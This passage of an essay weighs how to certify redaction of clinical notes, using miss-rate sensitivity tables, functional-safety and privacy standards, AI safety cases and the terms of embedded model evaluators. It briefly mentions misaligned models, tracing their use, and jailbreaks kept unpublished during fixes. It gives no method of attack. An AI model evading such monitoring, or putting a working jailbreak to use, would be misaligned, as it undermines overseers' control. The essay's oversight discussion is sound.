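| Change | Exposed patients, at most | Expected identifications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,020 | 0.10 |
| Use the observed miss rate instead of the upper limit | 700 | 0.07 |
| Reviewers notice 90% of affected notes | 790 | 0.08 |
| Reviewers notice 20% of affected notes | 1,790 | 0.18 |
| No margin for better attackers | 620 | 0.06 |
| A margin of 20 instead of 5 | 2,520 | 0.25 |
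| Publish the notes, with a 1 in 100 chance of use | 1,020 | 10 |

The chance that someone uses an exposed note affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 100, while no other assumption changes it by more than a factor of about 2.5. This assumption also has the least evidence behind it. The hospitals could test it by planting fictional patients with working telephone numbers and waiting for calls, but by the rule of three they would need about 30,000 fictional patients, and no calls, to support a figure of 1 in 10,000.

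The certificate should give the number of exposed patients as its main result and describe the access controls beside it. An expected figure of 0.1 is less precise than it looks, because the hospitals could get almost any figure by choosing a different chance of use.

The number of notes per patient also matters. If the same 100,000 notes came from about 2,100 patients with 47 notes each, and the leftover identifiers were scattered at random, up to 22% of patients could still have a direct identifier in their notes, instead of 0.5%.

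### What existing standards ask about miss rates

Functional safety is the engineering of equipment people rely on to prevent accidents, such as a valve that shuts off gas. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, comes closest to setting a maximum miss rate. It defines four levels, each with a range for the probability of failure on demand, which is the average probability that a safety function fails when needed. The last column applies the rule of three to the upper end of each range.

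| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Tests without a failure needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The level belongs to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve, which is another argument for certifying processes instead of models.

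A 0.5% miss rate would fall within level 2 of IEC 61508 only for a function that people need no more than about once a year. For functions in constant use, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and even level 1 allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours. A redaction model that misses 1 identifier in 10,000 and processes 1,000 an hour would miss one about every ten hours. If each miss counted as a dangerous failure, that rate would be 10,000 times the level 1 limit.

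The calculated probabilities also mainly concern random hardware faults, such as a valve that sticks. Software faults come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do, so the standard prescribes development methods for them instead of a failure rate. A redaction model's misses are more like software faults, since it may miss the same unfamiliar surname every time. The standard's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

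ISO/IEC 27559, an international framework for de-identification published in 2022, is closer to the subject but less numerical. An organisation following it assesses who will receive the data and what threats they pose, examines the data, estimates how identifiable people are, and keeps managing the risk after release. The framework sets no maximum miss rate for redaction software. An organisation could use the invented certificate as evidence within this framework, but would still have to choose and justify its own limit.

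The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published principles in 2025 for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Under these principles, a developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans further assessment after release, and justifies its conclusion. The principles set no maximum miss rate, which makes sense for a filter, because attackers' effort and skill matter more than an average miss rate over fixed prompts. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not seek to mandate requirements.

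The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter for the most capable models. Companies that sign it set their own criteria for acceptable risk, leave a safety margin, and test whether their safeguards withstand attacks. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code sets no numerical limit on how often a filter may miss.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its duties under EU and Californian rules, would not cover most redaction tools either, because it addresses catastrophic and systemic risks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI defines these as a single incident that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A leaked hospital note is far below that threshold. The framework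 is still a useful precedent for giving certificates an expiry date, since OpenAI reassesses its model reports at least every six months.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. A safety case needs no standard miss rate. The developer chooses the claim, and reviewers judge whether the evidence supports it.

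*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guidelines also call for several senior managers to review each safety case, any of whom could veto the training run. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and the company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. These ideas would suit redaction too. A hospital could stop exporting notes when nobody responds to a reported leak, and keep a list of everyone who received each file.

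Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let development continue, so companies might carry on as before with "a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to safety cases for frontier models. It applies less to leftover names in a set of notes, because reviewers can count those, but it applies fully to the invented certificate's factor of five for better attackers, which has no scientific basis.

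### Who may inspect

A certificate is more credible if someone other than the developer does the testing, but outside testers need access and the right to publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

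On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements, on differing terms, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

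Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project that put six people inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

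Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers it well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers. A few weeks is also short compared with the continuous assessment that GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

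These agreements mostly concern how models behave and how companies monitor them, but certifiers of redaction models could face similar terms. A ban on publishing results about internal models would be a particular problem. A company may use its own unreleased model to redact users' conversations before contractors read them, and the ban would keep the public from learning that model's miss rate.

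Some restrictions on publication are reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Someone who finds a working jailbreak or a patient's name in a published file shouldn't publicize it while others can still use it. But a miss rate, its upper limit and the sample size reveal no patient's name and hardly any trade secrets. A certifier could agree to withhold the examples but insist on publishing these numbers.

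Outsiders need less permission to audit a safeguard when its output is public. For example, anyone can repeat the Imperial College audit on the clusters that Anthropic published. Legislators could also set minimum terms for private assessments. OpenAI has backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

### Formal guarantees, tests or restricted access

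Some privacy researchers want formal guarantees such as differential privacy. These guarantees protect every person in the data, including those with rare surnames, and don't weaken when attackers get better models. A regulator could check the mathematics and the code instead of guessing what future readers will know.

Differential privacy can't produce a readable copy of one patient's note because it hides what is particular to each person, which is what a researcher reads the note to learn. A formal guarantee with a high ε can also be almost meaningless. Requiring a strict guarantee makes sense for counts and summaries, as in Google's study of image requests, but would effectively ban sharing clinical notes. No comparable guarantee exists for chatbot filters.

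Others would accept tested performance with a safety margin, much as US expert determination does. This lets researchers use real text, and testing can improve the safeguard, as it did with bc2. But a test covers only the attackers someone thought to try, and published text stays available to later ones. The invented certificate's margin of five could easily be too small. In Wen and Li's selected interviews, attackers on average still identified most of the people after Presidio masked names, so a margin of five would not make sense for such text.

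Testing is much better evidence that a safeguard is adequate when an organisation can withdraw the text than when it cannot. A regulator could reasonably refuse to certify the release of free text about sensitive subjects on the public internet, however good the test result.

The remaining option is to control who reads the text and stop claiming that it is anonymous. Ford and colleagues' case for secure environments depends largely on this approach. It avoids applying the label "anonymous" to notes that mention the only vet on the island, who could be identified without a name. It also reduces the quantity that had the largest effect on the result in the invented certificate. Hospitals would then treat the notes as personal data and take on the legal duties that follow.

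However, people with approved access can still misuse the notes. A researcher can recognise a neighbour without a web search and may leave no trace in the logs. If an intruder steals the whole collection, access controls fail for every patient at once. Redaction is then the main protection, and any identifiers the model missed are exposed. Restricted access also excludes students, small laboratories and outside critics who might find errors in published research. These objections are good reasons to keep redacting and testing inside a secure environment, but they don't make public release safer. For clinical notes, restricted access with a tested redaction process looks like the most defensible combination. The certificate should describe the notes as de-identified, not anonymous, unless a separate legal assessment supports calling them anonymous.
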